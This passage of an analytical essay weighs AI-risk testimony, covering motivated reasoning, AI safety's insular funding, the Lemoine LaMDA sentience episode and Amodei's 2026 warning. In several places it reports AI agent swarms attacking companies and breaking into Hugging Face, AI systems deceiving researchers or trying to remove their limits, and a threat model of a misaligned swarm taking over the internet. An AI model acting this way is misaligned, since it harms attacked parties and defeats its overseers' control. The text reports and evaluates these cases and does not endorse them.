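None of these motives requires dishonesty. Seth Herd, who studied how cognitive bias arises in the brain before turning to AI alignment in 2022, thinks motivated reasoning affects both camps. In his account, the brain learns from rewards, and people find it rewarding to be right and to reach answers their peers like. A thought that threatens a valued belief feels unpleasant, so people turn their attention elsewhere before they have consciously considered it. Among people who study AI risk, he suggests, the valued belief could be the promise of a bright future, a favourite theory, or an image of oneself as brave enough to confront the prospect of doom.

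In the experiments Herd reviews, people typically rated evidence 8% to 16% higher when it suited them, and were nearly twice as likely to choose reading that supported their side. Being well informed gave little protection against this bias. Taber and Lodge (2006) found that the best-informed people with the strongest political views spent 25% to 50% longer on arguments they disliked, and used most of the extra time to find fault, although the researchers had told them to be objective.

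Some of this may be reasonable, because people with different starting beliefs should find different evidence convincing. Herd therefore puts more trust in experiments that vary only the motive. Dawson and colleagues (2002) gave people a puzzle in which they had to find the cards that could disprove a rule. About half solved it when the rule implied that they might die early or supported an unflattering stereotype about them, compared with about 15% otherwise.

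Herd worries mainly that small biases multiply. People choose which evidence to read, judge it, remember some of it, and then trust colleagues who have done the same. He guesses that a typical scientist who should be 50% sure of something could end up 69% sure, and someone in an echo chamber 97% sure. He stresses that several of the numbers behind these results are guesses. The results show how biases could build up, but can't be used to correct anybody's estimate.

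He also thinks bias can enter through the way a person sets up the question. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a disaster, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares listed things that must all go right to avoid a disaster, and put the risk above 90%. An invented example shows how much the set-up can matter. If someone habitually gives every item on a list of six a 60% chance, then:

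- If all six must happen for a disaster, the risk is 0.6⁶ ≈ 5%
- If all six must happen for safety, the risk is 1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 95%

Neither list is dishonest, and someone with consistent beliefs would get the same answer from both. But someone who stops at the first answer they like may never try the other list. Herd concludes that nearly everyone in the debate is too confident, a criticism that applies to both the 5% and the 90% figures.

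### An insular field

Herd's worry about trusted colleagues applies especially to a close-knit field like AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes AI safety researchers who share funders, offices, homes and sometimes partners, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Much of their money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had spent more than $205 million on the field since January 2024. A researcher who came to think the danger was small might lose both grants and friends.

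Many of these researchers publish on their own forums instead of in academic journals, so fewer outsiders check their work. Transformer quotes critics of research on "scheming", meaning AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals. The critics wrote that a small, close-knit group had produced most of the alarming papers, and that worried researchers may read too much into a model's behaviour. They compared these researchers with those who, fifty years ago, wanted to believe that apes could learn language. The critics still consider the danger serious, which is why they want better evidence.

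The Transformer article drew many replies. Some readers called it out of date, saying that training programmes now advertise to the general public and that most graduates of one leading programme publish at mainstream conferences. Others doubted that universities were less insular, or thought that fast-moving fields normally work through close-knit groups. One person who runs a safety programme agreed with the criticism and complained that the community rushes ahead without checking its assumptions. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so it had some reason not to publish the article, which makes the article more credible.

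There is also evidence against simple groupthink. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, reports more opposition to the field's standard views than the interviewer expected. But many of the experts still thought the main threat was AI taking control from humans, and people can disagree about solutions while sharing an exaggerated idea of the problem.

Because the worried researchers are an insular group, their number is weaker evidence of risk, but their insularity doesn't show whether they overstate or understate it. Their funders care about AI risk, which could lead them to overstate it, but many of their friends work at the companies they are supposed to criticise, which could have the opposite effect.

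### Whether the companies' warnings are a sales pitch

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects three theories about the companies' motives: that they are hyping their products, distracting people from present harms, or seeking rules that only large, well-connected companies can meet. Readers can partly check his reasons.

Alexander points first to experts with no stake in the companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. This is good evidence that people can be worried without hoping to sell anything, but it doesn't establish his stronger claim that these researchers are "just as concerned" as company insiders, since the survey figures he gives don't compare the two groups.

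Alexander also observes that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Profit therefore can't explain where their belief came from, but it may affect when and how loudly they repeat it, and which remedies they propose. His last argument, that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", counts against a deliberate conspiracy, but sincere executives could still drift towards the warnings that suit them.

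The companies' conduct gives the cynics more support. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies called for a worldwide slowdown in June, and in the same fortnight released new flagship models and filed to go public. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) found no substantive sign in September that Anthropic was restraining its own development. A company that sincerely fears the technology might still race because it trusts its rivals even less, so this behaviour fits sincerity and hypocrisy almost equally well. It does show that the companies had not yet given up much by issuing their warnings.

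Other people who warn about AI are among the companies' harshest critics. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, joined a coalition attacking Anthropic shortly before the company's share sale. In its statement, published in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the coalition complained that Anthropic warns of AI that could escape human control "yet races to build it first". Such criticism is hard to explain if everyone who warns about AI is helping to sell it.

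### Why AI experts give higher estimates than superforecasters

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as superforecasters did. Readers argued about why in the comments on *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. One attributed the gap to safety workers' "giant financial and status incentive" to inflate the danger. Another replied that a person who wanted to be rich and famous could find a thousand better careers. The first answered that safety workers' jobs and standing still depend on the risk being high. That is a fair point, because people can find it hard to conclude that their field is unnecessary when it pays their salary, even if the salary is too modest to have drawn them to it.

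A third reader objected that motive could equally explain why someone's estimate is too low, since AI developers gain money and admiration if the risk seems low. The same explanation could also be applied to nuclear war or climate change. An explanation that fits any result so easily needs separate evidence, and nobody in the thread offered any.

Selection can also bias estimates in either direction. People who think the risk is below 1% are unlikely to become safety researchers, and generalist forecasters who think it is higher may already have left to work on AI safety. Some explanations don't involve motive. The organisers showed everyone a list of earlier estimates, most of them around 5%, and the blogger titotal suggested that the experts stayed close to it while the superforecasters were more willing to depart from it. Another commenter doubted that most of the experts worked on safety,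 but later became less sure.

In the tournament's short-range questions, the experts underestimated AI's progress, which counts against a general habit of exaggeration. But those questions did not concern harm, so the results don't settle whether the experts exaggerate the risk of it.

The argument resumed in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, which describes a two-month project in which neither worried experts nor sceptics changed their views much. The superforecaster David Mathers argued that the two sides' motives are unequal. He said that safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, while a superforecaster loses little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. He therefore thought the sceptics' unwillingness to move was a bad sign for the worried group's arguments.

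Alex Lawsen replied that the organisers had chosen those superforecasters for their scepticism. Mathers conceded this, but pointed out that the superforecasters in the earlier tournament had hardly changed their minds either, and nobody had chosen them for scepticism. Mathers's evidence suggests that the arguments fail to persuade many careful outsiders. It is weaker evidence about motive, because people known for distrusting dramatic predictions also have a reputation to protect.

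### What a motive does to the evidence

Likelihood ratios show how far to discount a speaker with a motive. In the earlier invented example, engineers warned 60% of the time when a system was dangerous and 20% of the time when it was safe, so a warning raised even odds to 75%. Now suppose that warnings bring attention, and half of the engineers who would have kept quiet speak up for that reason:

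- If the system is dangerous, 60% + (half of 40%) = 80% warn
- If the system is safe, 20% + (half of 80%) = 60% warn

The ratio falls from 3 to 80/60, or about 1.33, and a warning now raises a 50% probability only to 57%. The probability should drop below 50% only if engineers warned more often about safe systems than about dangerous ones. So a reader who concludes that AI must be safe because a company profits from fear has overcorrected, and so has one who treats Nvidia's profits as proof that Huang is wrong.

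All this concerns testimony, where the reader has only the speaker's word. An argument or a test result can be checked independently. If an engineer publishes a test result and her critics reproduce it, her motives no longer affect whether to believe it. Her motives are still a reason to ask what she left out, because publishing only some true results can mislead.

### Checks for motive

Readers can't observe a speaker's motives, but they can ask what the speaker risked by making a statement. If warning would end their careers, perhaps only 30% of engineers would warn about a dangerous system and 5% about a safe one. The ratio is then 30/5 = 6, and a warning raises the probability of danger from 50% to 86%. Personal risk makes a warning stronger evidence only if it deters false warnings more than true ones. It also makes silence less reassuring. With these numbers, an engineer's silence should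 lower the reader's estimate only from 50% to about 42%, compared with 33% in the original example. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff combed through research before publication. Another former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. A lack of alarming papers from such a company is therefore weak evidence of safety.

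By this standard, the companies risk fairly little when they issue general warnings. *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026) reported that talk of an apocalypse did not put investors off. The warnings do carry some political risk. Senator Bernie Moreno accused Dario Amodei of being "alarmist" shortly before Anthropic's share sale, according to *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026). Companies usually give up more by acting on their concerns than by writing essays about them. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Mythos Preview, although the decision also brought it publicity.

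Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people whose interests conflict. LEAP found few differences between the forecasts of experts in different professions, which would be surprising if each profession's forecasts followed its interests. But rivals can also benefit from agreeing. According to Legum, Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, said in September that people should believe staff at Anthropic and OpenAI when they call their companies' models very dangerous. Musk gains if the public distrusts those models, so his support adds little. An endorsement from a company that would lose business by giving it would add more.

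Reasons that don't depend on trusting the speaker also help. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling Mythos Preview exceptional, but Epoch AI compared the model with others on a range of tests and confirmed part of the claim. A company deserves more trust when it gives outsiders enough access to prove it wrong.

A change of mind is more informative when it goes against a person's interests or friends than when their whole circle shifts together. In the Forecasting Research Institute project, both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. The researchers thought this was mainly because a peer's change would signal new evidence, but they could not rule out a wish to fit in. It therefore helps to ask what prompted a change and what else changed at the time. Robert de Neufville's change of mind about AI forecasters suited his work, but he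 also cited contest results that anyone can look up.

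## What the 2022 Google chatbot episode does and does not show

In June 2022 the public learned that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's chatbot was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences of its own. Some people still cite the episode to argue that technical people can fool themselves, others that companies get rid of insiders who speak up, and others that warnings about AI are hype. It is a good case for learning to judge a speaker's credibility, because Lemoine had inside access and a lot to lose, but almost every other expert thought he was wrong.

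### From a bias test to a dismissal

Lemoine, who was 41, had worked at Google for seven years and had long experience with personalisation algorithms, according to The Irish Times' *Google engineer put on leave after saying AI chatbot has become sentient* (2022). He belonged to the company's Responsible AI group, and in the autumn of 2021 he began testing LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), Google's system for generating chatbots, for discrimination and hate speech. Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022) adds that he was a Christian mystic priest. He asked the chatbot about religion to see whether it was prejudiced against any faith, then continued out of personal interest, and one day it replied that it had a soul.

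On 28 March 2022 Lemoine held four conversations with LaMDA, and two days later a colleague held five more. They combined these into one interview for an internal memo. Lemoine (2022) explained in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* that they had reordered some exchanges and reworded some of their own questions, marking the reworded questions as edited. They kept LaMDA's wording, though they sometimes joined several replies into one. The memo linked to the full transcripts so that colleagues could check them.

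Lemoine sent the memo to executives in April. Google's ethicists and technologists reviewed it and told him there was no evidence LaMDA was sentient "(and lots of evidence against it)". Lemoine said one vice president laughed at him. He reportedly tried to hire a lawyer for LaMDA and spoke to representatives of a congressional committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. In early June the company put him on paid leave for breaking confidentiality rules. Before he left, he sent a message headed "LaMDA is sentient" to a mailing list of 200 people.

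The Washington Post reported the story on 11 June, and Lemoine published the interview online. Google replied that it employed him as a software engineer, not an ethicist. Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* that almost all AI researchers agreed he was wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the idea "nonsense on stilts". Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, compared Lemoine to a dog that hears a gramophone and thinks its master is inside.

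On 14 June, Lemoine wrote on Twitter, "My opinions about LaMDA's personhood and sentience are based on my religious beliefs" (Waite, 2022, *Blake Lemoine on the ethical implications of Google's 'sentient' AI*). He added that no scientific framework existed for deciding such questions and that Google would not let him and his colleagues build one.

Google fired the engineer on 22 July. Israel Hayom's *Google fires engineer who claimed company's AI chatbot 'sentient'* (2022) reports that the company called his claims "wholly unfounded" and accused him of persistently violating its employment and data security policies.

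### Why the interview was weak evidence

Lemoine asked leading questions. Early in the interview, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. It replied, "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person." He later told it that the purpose of the conversation was to convince more engineers that it was a person. A Google spokesman, quoted in the BBC's *Google engineer says Lamda AI system may have its own feelings*, said that LaMDA tended to go along with leading questions and could just as easily write about being an ice cream dinosaur.

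Reed Berkowitz tried Lemoine's question on GPT-3, a similar model from OpenAI, but changed "sentient" to "not sentient". Some runs produced replies that the model was not sentient, and one produced an emphatic reply that it was. The philosopher David Chalmers described this test in a talk published by Boston Review and concluded that such fragile reports are not compelling evidence of consciousness.

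LaMDA also made plainly false claims about itself, such as that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family. When Lemoine pointed out that it often mentioned experiences he knew it had not had, such as being in a classroom, it replied that it was trying to empathise. LaMDA had learned from human conversation, in which people talk about classrooms, families and the fear of death. Its statement that being turned off would be "exactly like death" could therefore have come from the same source as these false claims.

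The likelihood ratio shows how little such statements prove. Suppose that a sentient chatbot with this training would claim to have feelings 95% of the time under Lemoine's questioning, and one without any feelings would do so 90% of the time. The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06. A reader who had given LaMDA a 1% chance of being sentient should raise it only to about 1.06%. (These percentages are invented, like those in the calculations that follow.)

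Lemoine later described his reasoning as more scientific than his tweet suggests. In YES! Magazine (2023), he recalled suspecting that he was seeing what he wanted to see, and spending months on experiments that might prove him wrong but did not. But in June 2022 he had written that, "rather than thinking in scientific terms", he had listened to LaMDA as it "spoke from the heart".

The two accounts may be compatible. Theos' *Is there anybody in there?* (2022) reports Blake Lemoine's argument that sentience has no accepted scientific definition, so people have to rely on personal, spiritual or religious beliefs. He may have thought that experiments could refute his belief but never establish it. But passing a test supports a belief only if the belief would probably have failed the test if it were false, and a chatbot that was not sentient but imitated human conversation very well might have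 passed all of his tests.

### One convinced tester among a thousand

Google's spokesman said that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that the company knew of nobody else who had reacted as Lemoine did, according to Axios' *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022). The group's size matters because a large enough group will probably include somebody who makes an unusual mistake.

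Suppose that 1,000 people test a chatbot that has no feelings, and that each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly becoming convinced that it does. The chance that nobody is convinced is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one believer is therefore:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

| Testers | Chance of at least one mistaken believer | Expected number of believers |
|---|---|---|
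| 300 | 26% | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% | 10 |
| 800 million | Practically certain | 800,000 |

The result hardly changes if some testers are easier to persuade than others. If 990 of the 1,000 testers could never be convinced and the other ten each had a 10% chance of being convinced, the probability of convincing at least one would be about 65%.

Suppose that a chatbot with real feelings would convince 1% of its testers. At least one of the 1,000 testers would almost certainly be convinced, so the likelihood ratio in favour of sentience is about 1/0.63, or 1.6. Learning only that somebody at Google was convinced should therefore raise a 1% estimate of the chance of sentience to about 1.6%.

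The total number of believers is more informative. With the same figures, the chance that exactly one of the 1,000 would be convinced is 37% if the chatbot has no feelings and 0.04% if it has them, a ratio of more than 800 to 1 against sentience. News reports focused on the one man who was convinced, but the hundreds who apparently were not were potentially much better evidence.

This calculation assumes that a sentient system would persuade more people, which is doubtful if a system without feelings could write the same words. It also counts silence as disbelief, but any colleagues who half-agreed with Lemoine had good reason to keep quiet after seeing what happened to him. And he may not have been quite alone, since his colleague conducted five of the nine conversations and the memo uses "we" throughout.

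### What his job qualified him to judge

The episode proves that technical work on AI does not guarantee sound judgement about it, since one counterexample is enough to rule out a guarantee. This doesn't make technical credentials useless, because most of the people who talked to LaMDA and were apparently unconvinced had similar credentials. Finding out whether engineers resist such mistakes better than other people do would require letting both groups talk to the same chatbot and comparing the results.

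Lemoine's credentials also fitted the question poorly, since knowing how to personalise search results or test for prejudice does not qualify a person to detect consciousness. His case is a fair example of epistemic trespassing. But Google's remark that he was not an ethicist missed the point, because an ethicist can advise on how to treat a sentient machine but has no special means of recognising one. Several of his critics were also outside their fields, including Brynjolfsson, who studies the economic effects of automation.

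Lemoine also alleged that LaMDA was biased, and these claims deserved a separate judgement. Fortune (2022) reported his claim that LaMDA had produced a racial stereotype when he asked it to imitate a Black man from Georgia, and had described Muslims as more violent than Christians. Finding such replies was his job, and anyone with access to LaMDA could have tried the same prompts. Rejecting his claim that LaMDA was sentient gave readers little reason to dismiss his claims of bias. Google responded that LaMDA had been through 11 ethics reviews, but outsiders could not check either side's account.

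### What a survey adds to the anecdote

People attributed minds to chatbots long before LaMDA. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT built ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist. According to Axios, he was horrified by how quickly his secretary began to treat it as a confidant. Her reaction and Lemoine's show that people can be tempted to see a mind in a chatbot, but two cases don't show how many people give in to that temptation.

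For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 American adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as having a point of view of one's own, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. Respondents estimated the chance that no AI system would ever have subjective experience, and some also estimated the chance that one would exist by a given date.

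| Median estimate | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI has subjective experience now (May 2024) | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

The typical American did not think that chatbots had feelings, and was only slightly more open to the idea than the typical researcher. But the averages for 2024 were much higher than the medians, at about 12% for researchers and 16% for the public. Half of the researchers answered 1% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 24%:

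(12.47% − 0.5 × 1%) / 0.5 ≈ 24%

A sizeable minority of researchers therefore took the possibility seriously two years after their field had firmly rejected Lemoine's claim. They were considering newer systems than LaMDA, so they may not have disagreed with that verdict. Neither an anecdote about one believer nor a collection of scornful tweets could have revealed this spread of opinion.

The survey also suggests that more people may come to believe that AI systems have minds. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Most AI researchers didn't think subjective experience was necessary for any of the listed tasks. If AI systems do those jobs well, many people could conclude that the systems have feelings, while researchers would see no reason to.

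Only 6.2% of the invited researchers took part. The invitation mentioned AI but not consciousness, which should have limited how many volunteered because they already cared about consciousness. A bigger problem is that AI researchers are experts on how to build these systems, and may know no more than anyone else about what produces experience. Dreksler and colleagues recommend surveying philosophers of mind and neuroscientists too. Their survey is good evidence of what people believed in 2024, but even a larger survey would not test whether AI systems are conscious.

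### Whether Google silenced him

Lemoine lost his job after raising a concern, first internally and then in public. Google had already forced out Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its Ethical AI team. Gebru's departure followed a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Kahn suggests that the earlier dismissals made Lemoine's suspension bigger news.

Google still had a plausible reason for firing him. Most companies would object if an employee published internal conversations about an unreleased product, whatever the conversations contained. Google also reviewed his claims, and called the review extensive in a statement to Engadget (*Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*). This one case doesn't show whether the company was enforcing its rules normally or punishing an embarrassing opinion. It would help to know how Google treated employees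 who leaked flattering material.

The episode is better evidence about the effects of secrecy. If outside scientists had been able to examine LaMDA, the public would not have had to choose between an engineer's word and Google's.

His willingness to lose his job also shows that he was probably sincere. But it is weak evidence that he was right, because someone just as certain but mistaken would have taken the same risk.

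### Whether the critics were too sure

Lemoine in turn accused Google of relying on faith. According to AI and Faith, he wrote "That's not science. That's faith" about his boss, who he said did not believe computer programs could be people and was never going to change her mind.

His complaint has some merit. In Scientific American's *Google Engineer Claims AI Chatbot Is Sentient*, the neuroscientist Giandomenico Iannetti said that we have no "metric" for showing that an AI is aware of its own existence, and that we can't prove such awareness beyond doubt even in humans. Scientists infer it from outward signs such as brain activity. Without an accepted test, it is hard to see how Google could have had "lots of evidence" that LaMDA was not sentient.

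That phrase made Chalmers curious about what the evidence might be. In his talk at the NeurIPS conference in November 2022, he asked anyone who denies that language models are conscious to name a feature the models lack and give good reasons to think that consciousness requires it. Biology is one candidate, but he argues that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system are connected, not what they are made of. Senses and a body are another, though he doubts that either is necessary, since a mind without them might still think about mathematics or its own existence.

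A third objection is that language models only predict text. Marcus argued in 2022 that LaMDA's words therefore did not mean anything. Chalmers replies that this confuses how a system is trained with what it does afterwards. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that can see and fly. Similarly, training a system to predict text might cause it to develop an internal model of the world, because such a model would improve its predictions.

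Chalmers still saw no strong evidence that the language models of 2022 were conscious. His arguments weaken the case against consciousness but do little to support the case for it. The critics were right that Lemoine had not supplied good evidence, and Axios had good reason to call imitation a "much more likely explanation". Those who said LaMDA certainly felt nothing claimed more than their methods could establish. But the lack of a test for consciousness does not make LaMDA 50% likely to have been conscious, just as it does not make a kettle 50% likely to be conscious.

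### Sutskever's "slightly conscious"

Ilya Sutskever, a far better-known scientist who co-founded OpenAI and was then its chief scientist, made a similar suggestion four months before the Lemoine story. On 9 February 2022 he tweeted that "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious."

Many of his peers were scornful. Analytics India Magazine's *Is AI conscious already?* reports that LeCun answered "Nope" and argued that consciousness would need a kind of architecture no existing network had. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London replied that a large field of wheat may be "slightly pasta" in the same sense (Cuthbertson, 2022, *Artificial intelligence may already be ‘slightly conscious’, AI scientists warn*). Futurism noted that other critics called the remark a "sales pitch" for OpenAI.

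Sutskever also had defenders. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote "agree", according to *The Black Box Awakens* (2022). Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT, was disappointed to see prominent colleagues ridicule the idea, though he was not sure that any existing model was conscious. Sam Altman, Sutskever's chief executive, thought it very unlikely that GPT-3 or its successor would be conscious.

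Lemoine lost his job. Sutskever later founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at about $30 billion, according to Al-Sibai's *There's Something Very Weird About This $30 Billion AI Startup*. Sutskever's high status may have helped excuse his strange opinion, but the men also behaved differently. Sutskever wrote one sentence about networks in general, while Lemoine released confidential conversations and demanded that Google treat LaMDA as an employee.

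Lemoine also made a stronger claim than Sutskever. He asserted that one particular system was a person, which was easier to attack. Sutskever hedged his tweet with "may be" and "slightly," so someone who thought the idea had a 1% chance of being true could honestly have written it, and nobody could say what would prove him wrong.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, implied that companies such as OpenAI encouraged beliefs like Lemoine's by promoting language models as a path to human-like intelligence. Miles Brundage, who worked on AI policy at OpenAI, did not think its communications were responsible. Lemoine started talking to LaMDA months before Sutskever's tweet, so the tweet probably did not give him the idea, but years of similar talk in the industry could have made it seem more plausible.

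Sutskever has also suggested a better kind of evidence. *Ilya Sutskever's test for AI consciousness* compares his proposal with one by the philosopher Susan Schneider and the physicist Edwin Turner. In both, researchers train a system on text that contains nothing about consciousness and then see whether it talks about the subject as humans do. If it did, imitation would be a much less likely explanation than it was for LaMDA. The test would be hard to carry out, because human writing is full of references to feelings and inner life, and researchers would have to remove them all from the training text.

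### Sentience and danger are different claims

People often cite Lemoine in arguments about whether AI warnings are hype, but he did not warn that LaMDA would hurt anyone. He called it "a sweet kid who just wants to help the world be a better place". If he had been right that LaMDA was sentient, the main victim would have been LaMDA, because Google was using it without its consent.

Whether a system has feelings does not determine whether it is dangerous. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, it was a security breach whether or not the agents experienced anything. Researchers generally regard cats and mice as conscious, as Chalmers notes, but neither animal could carry out an attack like that.

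In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of the public and 46% of AI researchers agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without it, while 14% and 25% disagreed. Those who agreed could be right, for instance if such a system had its own reasons to resist people. But sentience would still be only one of several possible sources of danger, so a mistake about LaMDA's feelings is almost no evidence about the risk of cyberattacks or engineered viruses.

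Lemoine's claim does not belong on a list of failed forecasts either. He was describing the inner state of an existing system, not predicting what AI would be able to do or what damage it would cause. Experts have good reasons to think him wrong, but no later event settled the matter, and he still held the belief when Futurism interviewed him in 2023.

Gebru argued at the time that the debate about sentience was taking attention away from the harm AI systems could do to people, including the kind of prejudice Lemoine had originally been looking for.

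### The Lemoine effect

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the episode illustrates a general problem with warnings about AI. In If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *The Lemoine Effect*, part of an online supplement to their book, they describe it roughly as follows:

1. The most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early.
2. Other people dismiss it, correctly, because the technology does not yet justify it.
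3. The technology improves, but society has learned not to take that concern seriously, so raising it again is difficult.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think LaMDA was conscious, and their best guess is that later systems were not either. Their point is about how people respond to warning signs. In science fiction, a machine's claim to have feelings is a bright red line that decent characters respect. In reality, they write, companies and governments first cross a "dull reddish-brown line", get used to ignoring it, and carry on as the colour becomes redder. They see the same pattern in early cases of AI systems deceiving researchers or trying to remove limits on themselves, so they doubt that a future "warning shot" will make the world take the danger seriously.

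The first step partly follows from arithmetic. If a thousand people watch a technology and each has a different threshold for alarm, the person with the lowest threshold will speak first. That alarm will be earlier than everyone else's but not necessarily too early, since the others may be complacent. DeepMind researchers warned early, in 2021, that people would trust chatbots too much, and events since then have supported their warning, so the claim that all first alarms come too early is too strong.

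The third step matters most, and the evidence on it is mixed. Lemoine's memo provides some support. In it, he told LaMDA that people had made false claims about AI sentience for so long that engineers were now very sceptical. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this process, although it had evidently begun well before Lemoine. Dreksler and colleagues note that as late as 2025, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous".

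Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the instructions that companies give their models. Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to treat questions about its own consciousness as open, without definitely claiming or denying that it has experiences. OpenAI's guidelines of April 2025 told its models not to make confident claims either way. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as suppressing the symptom without addressing the underlying question. But the instructions rule out confident denials as well as confident claims, which would be odd if the aim were to suppress the subject. They may reflect how little anyone knows. The instructions also make a model's statements about itself even less useful as evidence, since the company has told it how to answer.

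There is also good evidence that people later took the subject more seriously. Five months after the story broke, Chalmers opened his NeurIPS talk with Lemoine's claim and treated it as a reason to investigate. In the following years, scientists and philosophers proposed indicators of consciousness that researchers could look for in AI systems. Anthropic hired a researcher to work on AI welfare and by 2025 had begun to assess possible welfare concerns about its models. In the 2024 survey, 85% of the public and 68% of AI researchers agreed that developers should start adding safeguards now, although it was unclear from the question whether these would protect people or AI systems.

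None of this completely refutes the effect. Interest might have grown even faster if Lemoine's claim, the first famous one, had been more careful, but nobody can test that. A rough comparison is OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019, which proved premature. Many people later suspected Anthropic of exaggerating what Mythos Preview could do, but large organisations still used the model to find flaws in their software. An early false alarm may make some people slower to react, but evidently not everyone stops listening.

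People can guard against the effect by remembering why they rejected the first alarm. LaMDA's statements deserved little weight because the system had learned from human conversation and Lemoine had asked it leading questions. Neither reason would apply to a system that had never read about consciousness and began to describe it without being asked. Anyone who dismissed that system's statements just by mentioning Lemoine would make the mistake Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

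## Putting the steps together on a warning from September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay that asked AI companies to slow down. He worried that a swarm (a large group of AI agents working together) could soon take over the internet. Nobody knows yet whether he was right. He has seen evidence that his readers can't, so they have to judge the warning largely by his credibility.

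### What Amodei claimed

Amodei bases his warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on an incident that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked another company. He thinks a more capable swarm with "a similar level of misalignment" could have done catastrophic damage. (A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.) He worries that in six months to a year such a swarm might be able to seize "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, and that the cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and a persistent one survives attempts to remove it.

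News reports changed the claim slightly. Amodei wrote that the damage would keep growing after that if AI became more powerful "without the necessary guardrails". Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, applied the condition to the takeover itself, reporting that it might happen unless companies devoted more time to safeguards. That is a fair reading, because the essay's purpose is to win more time for safety work. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, gave the damage as "billions of dollars", which could be a hundredth of Amodei's figure.

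Amodei forecast what AI would be able to do, so he could be right even if the internet is working normally in September 2027. He gave no probability and did not define a takeover. In Sabin's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026), Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, said the more useful question was what "take over" means in practice.

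To score the forecast, someone has to supply the missing thresholds. One possible choice gives two versions, both with a deadline of 12 September 2027:

- **Capability:** independent testers conclude that an existing swarm could, without safeguards, hijack 100 million computers and hold them for a month.
- **Harm:** a misaligned swarm actually does this and causes at least $100 billion of damage.

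A botnet that criminals ran with AI's help would not count towards the harm version, however costly it was, because Amodei was writing about agents that act against their developers' wishes.

### Which parts he is qualified to judge

Amodei has worked on AI for twelve years and runs a company whose best models are not public, so he is well placed to forecast how capable models will be in a year. He also has better evidence than most people about whether they will still be misaligned, although researchers have no reliable way to measure misalignment.

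Judging whether a swarm could keep control of millions of computers while people tried to remove it takes expertise in network security, and estimating the damage is a job for economists and insurers. Sabin reported that Amodei gave few specifics about how a takeover would happen. Amodei seemed to be extrapolating from outside evaluations of the OpenAI swarm, whose safety filters the company had switched off for a test. His essay is therefore expert testimony on the first half of the forecast but deserves much less weight on the second.

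### His earlier forecasts

Amodei's best-known forecast to have come due is about programming. In March 2025, he said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in a year it might be writing "essentially all of the code". After six months, ITPro reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* that the 90% forecast had not come true, though programmers were adopting AI tools quickly. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research charitably interpreted the forecast as being about Anthropic alone and still doubted that it had come true.

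By January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, was saying that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). Cherny had a product to promote, but if he was right, what Amodei had predicted within six months took at most ten at his own company, and his one-year forecast came true there slightly early.

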